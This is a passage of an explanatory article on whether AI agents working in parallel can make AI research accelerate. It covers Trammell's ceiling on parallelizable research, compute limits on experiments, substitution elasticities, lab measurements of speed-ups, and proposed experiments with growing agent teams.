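| 0.7 | 87% | 2.7 years | 130,000-fold |
| 0.4 | 93% | 4.5 years | 900-million-fold |

With a λ of 0.4, progress takes about three times as long to become ten times as fast. Software would also have to improve so much that it might reach a physical limit first. An r above 1 is therefore much weaker evidence for a sudden acceleration if agents work poorly in parallel.

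### Trammell's ceiling

All these calculations assume that λ stays the same however large the workforce becomes, so enough researchers could make progress as fast as anyone liked. In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, published in July 2026, Trammell replaces this assumption with a ceiling:

effective research input = the smaller of raw research input and the ceiling

Raw research input is the amount of research labour and equipment that a field has. The ceiling is the most the field can use at once with its present "parallelization technology", meaning its tools for dividing, coordinating and combining work. Trammell's example is the software Anthropic developed for teams of agents. Another is the test that let sixteen agents look for different bugs in the Linux kernel, which turned a job for one agent into a job for many.

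Suppose that raw input doubles every three months, the ceiling doubles every 12 months, and the ceiling starts ten times higher.

| Month | Raw input | Ceiling | Effective input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| 12 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| 24 | 256 | 40 | 40 |
| 36 | 4,096 | 80 | 80 |

The ceiling has no effect for the first 13 months, because 2^(t/3) does not reach 10 × 2^(t/12) until t = 4 × log₂(10), or 13.3 months. After that, effective input doubles only once a year, and by the end of the second year the company has about six times as many agents as it can use.

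Trammell expects a large one-time jump in the ceiling when machines replace human researchers. If the ceiling started 1,000 times higher instead of ten times higher, it would begin to matter after 40 months. Each further tenfold jump would delay this by another 13 months if growth rates stayed the same. In an accelerating loop, raw input would double faster and faster, so the delay would be shorter.

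Trammell describes three cases, depending on how fast the ceiling rises. A simple version of his model, which uses Jones's equation, shows where they come from. Suppose that the ceiling is proportional to A^π, so π measures how strongly better AI software raises it. Raw input is proportional to A. If π is at least 1, the ceiling keeps up with raw input and the usual result holds. If π is below 1, the ceiling eventually limits research, and the growth rate of software becomes proportional to

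A^(λπ − (1 − φ))

Progress then accelerates only if π is greater than 1/r. The table uses the averages from Chan and colleagues to show what happens after the ceiling starts to matter.

| Rise in the ceiling each time software doubles | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold or more | 76% | Progress accelerates as if there were no ceiling |
| 1.8-fold | 88% | Progress accelerates more slowly |
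| 1.65-fold | 100% | Progress continues at a constant rate |
| 1.4-fold | 126% | Progress slows down |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's cases. In the third, progress after automation can still be much faster than it was with human researchers, but the rate does not keep rising.

An r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for acceleration in this model. Trammell thinks fields have usually had fewer researchers than they could use. If so, historical data do not show how fast the ceiling rises. Anthropic used dozens of agents on Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026 and 1,000 on a second project in November, so the number that can work on one problem may be rising quickly, but nobody knows whether the second project needed all 1,000.

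The sharp ceiling is also a simplification. In the team experiments, adding more agents usually helped less and less, and sometimes it did harm. A gradual decline would slow progress earlier than the first table suggests, with no clear point where the limit takes effect.

### Better agents instead of more agents

A company can use its gains to make agents faster or smarter instead of running more of them. Neither change adds to the number of agents, which is what the ceiling limits, so Davidson's earlier argument for running fewer copies at a higher speed applies here. Trammell accepts that AI systems could improve their scientific judgement much more quickly than people can. He also thinks developers could eventually make teams of agents more varied in their thinking than human teams, although today they are much less varied. Agents also won't leave to start rival companies.

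*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to compare smarter agents with extra ones. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Older research implies that one more point on the index is worth about 16% to 35% more agents, so ten points would be worth between 4.5 and 20 times as many. The estimate is rough because it combines two studies that used different tasks and models. It may also undervalue intelligence, since Chan and colleagues note that even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

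Other researchers doubt that ability can replace numbers. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), greater efficiency adds AI workers, while greater capability lets AI do more kinds of research task. People do the tasks that AI can't, which limits total research capacity to

L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where L is the amount of human labour and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and the formula applies when σ is below 1. If σ is 0.5, capacity can reach at most 100 times L when AI does 90% of the tasks, and 10,000 times L when it does 99%.

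Greater capability, which in the model means the range of tasks agents can do, raises this limit, but only more AI labour can bring research closer to it. In the model, a fixed number of AI workers cannot sustain exponential growth because ideas keep getting harder to find. This is a serious problem for a company that relies only on making its agents more versatile. It is less serious if agents also get better at each task, which the model's definition of capability leaves out.

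Better shared memory could raise the limit on parallel work. Agents that kept learning during a project, and could pass on what they had learned without writing it all down, would repeat less work and need fewer messages, though they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

### Computing power for experiments

Agents also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. If software gains let a company run 1,000 times as many agents on the same chips, each agent would have far less computing power for experiments. This would limit progress even if the agents coordinated perfectly.

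Economists often combine the two inputs with the formula

R = [ w · L^ρ + (1 − w) · E^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

where R is research effort, L is research labour, E is computing power for experiments, w is the weight on labour, and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. Here σ measures how easily labour can replace computing power. If it is above 1, extra labour can keep raising research effort without more chips. The same is true when σ is exactly 1, where the formula becomes L^w · E^(1 − w). If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit. The table keeps computing power fixed and gives the two inputs equal weight.

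| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The result depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion.

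Eth and Davidson give reasons to think experiments can stay small. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Agents could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and work on prompts and other improvements that need little computing. More efficient software would reduce the computing each experiment needs, but this doesn't help if useful experiments have to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run. Chan and colleagues point out that a company that used efficiency gains to train more capable models would then have to scale up its experiments to match.

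Good ideas may also be useless without more chips for training. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is algorithm quality and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, improving A from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but improving it from 100 to 1,000 makes no difference. The real relationship is unlikely to be this severe, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that many past improvements helped large models much more than small ones.

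The time it takes to train each new model sets another limit. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studies how a small gain in research ability changes over a full development cycle. If the gain has doubled by the time the next model is ready six months later, the feedback can double it at most once every six months, however much research takes place in between. Burtsev notes that poor coordination and limits on parallel work could slow progress before the length of the cycle does. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could shorten the cycle. If software makes training 30 times as efficient, a company could finish a training run in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve the model.

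### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the uncertainty comes from the data. Computing power grew rapidly during the years that economists use to estimate r, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from extra chips, which would make their estimates of r too high. Estimates also use the computing needed to train a model, although the number of agents a company can run depends more directly on the computing needed to run one. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in an area, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose ideas proved useful. In two of their three areas, the 90% interval for r includes values below 1.

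Chan, Davidson and their colleagues cite Trammell's work when they warn that the models may not apply to extremely large amounts of research labour. Economists have checked the models only against growth of a few percent a year.

Cunningham, Trammell and colleagues used a different calculation that does not require a separate value for λ. In their data, tripling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about seven points. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort, including experiments, has also roughly tripled. For AI to sustain that pace without more people or chips, each seven-point gain must triple research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15%.

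To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them four times as productive. If AI had made no difference to productivity in early 2025, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over 16 points would be only 2% to 4% per point.

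They expect the figure to rise as AI takes over more of the research. But the 15% threshold could also rise. It is based on the assumption that tripling research effort still triples the efficiency of algorithms, as it did when companies had far fewer AI workers. If duplication and waiting halved this return, the threshold would be about 31%. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part of the calculation, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

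### What companies have measured

Several measurements suggest that AI progress has sped up. In a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, based on the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Readers can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

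METR also analysed figures OpenAI published that month on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

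According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, and its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. In November 2026, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported.

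Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow without help from AI, so AI could contribute a great deal while the trend stays steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer models. Burtsev points out that fast progress does not prove that feedback is amplifying itself, since more chips or staff can also speed up progress. Feedback can also be strong enough to amplify itself before anyone notices an acceleration.

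None of these measurements isolates the effect of parallel work, because the number of agents rose at the same time as their ability, the computing power for experiments and the amount of training data. Epoch AI faced the same problem when it studied an earlier acceleration in AI capabilities. Within a few months, companies had begun to train models to reason step by step, used more reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for successful attempts) and let models use more computing power for each answer. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration.

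By a rough calculation, the doubling at Anthropic is consistent with a wide range of values for λ. For AI to have doubled the speed of progress only by adding to research effort, that effort must have grown 2.7-fold if λ is 0.7, 5.7-fold if it is 0.4, and 32-fold if it is 0.2. Anthropic has reported that the lines of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If research effort had risen by the same amount, λ would be about a third. But agents can write eight times as much code without doing eight times as much research, and the calculation leaves out changes in staff, chips and the difficulty of finding ideas.

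### An experiment with growing teams

Trammell proposes an experiment in which larger and larger groups of agents work on a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun for a fixed time. This would directly measure how much efficiency is lost by working in parallel. Every group starts from the same program, so the larger groups don't face a harder problem at the start. This helps to separate the lost efficiency from the growing difficulty of finding ideas, since historical data mix the two together.

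If λ is constant at 0.4, each tenfold increase in agents should multiply progress by about 2.5. If there is a ceiling on the gains from adding agents, the multiplier should fall towards 1 as the groups grow. A lab could then improve the agents' coordination tools and see whether the ceiling moves.

Zhang and colleagues came fairly close with their teams of 1, 3, 7 and 15 workers, which reached almost equal results on the simulated processor. Dividing the logarithm of the speed-up by the logarithm of the increase in workers gives a rough equivalent of λ for each step up in team size.

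| Increase in workers | Simulated processor | Four software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| 7 to 15 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| 1 to 15 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The overall figures are close to Davidson's guess of 0.7. On the processor task, the last step brought a much smaller gain than the others, as we would expect if there were a ceiling, but the software tasks show no such pattern. Nearly every figure comes from a single run, so either result could be due to chance. The robot experiment by Xiao and colleagues gives lower values of about 0.4 for an increase from one station to eight. Those agents had no lead and had to wait for physical tests.

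Other studies are harder to use. Gao and colleagues compared teams of 2 to 14 agents, but they counted experiments instead of giving every team the same amount of time. The two Fermat projects differed in too many other ways. None of the controlled experiments used anywhere near 10,000 agents, so they provide almost no information about a ceiling in the thousands.

The NanoGPT problem has drawbacks for this purpose. Its past records are public, so agents may remember solutions from their training data, and different ideas may work on a small model than on a large one. The laboratory would also have to decide how to divide its chips. Giving each of 10,000 agents the eight chips that a record attempt requires would take 80,000 chips. If all the groups had the same number of chips, agents in the larger groups would have to wait for each other's experiments, and the result would reflect limits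 on both coordination and computing power. Running the experiment both ways would separate the two effects.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a similar experiment in which AI companies randomly vary how much labour and computing power their research teams receive. This would be expensive with human researchers but cheaper with AI agents. They also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both doubled.

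A single experiment could find the ceiling for one generation of agents. To tell which of Trammell's three cases applies, a laboratory would have to repeat the experiment as models and their coordination tools improve, and compare how fast the ceiling rises with how fast the number of agents grows.
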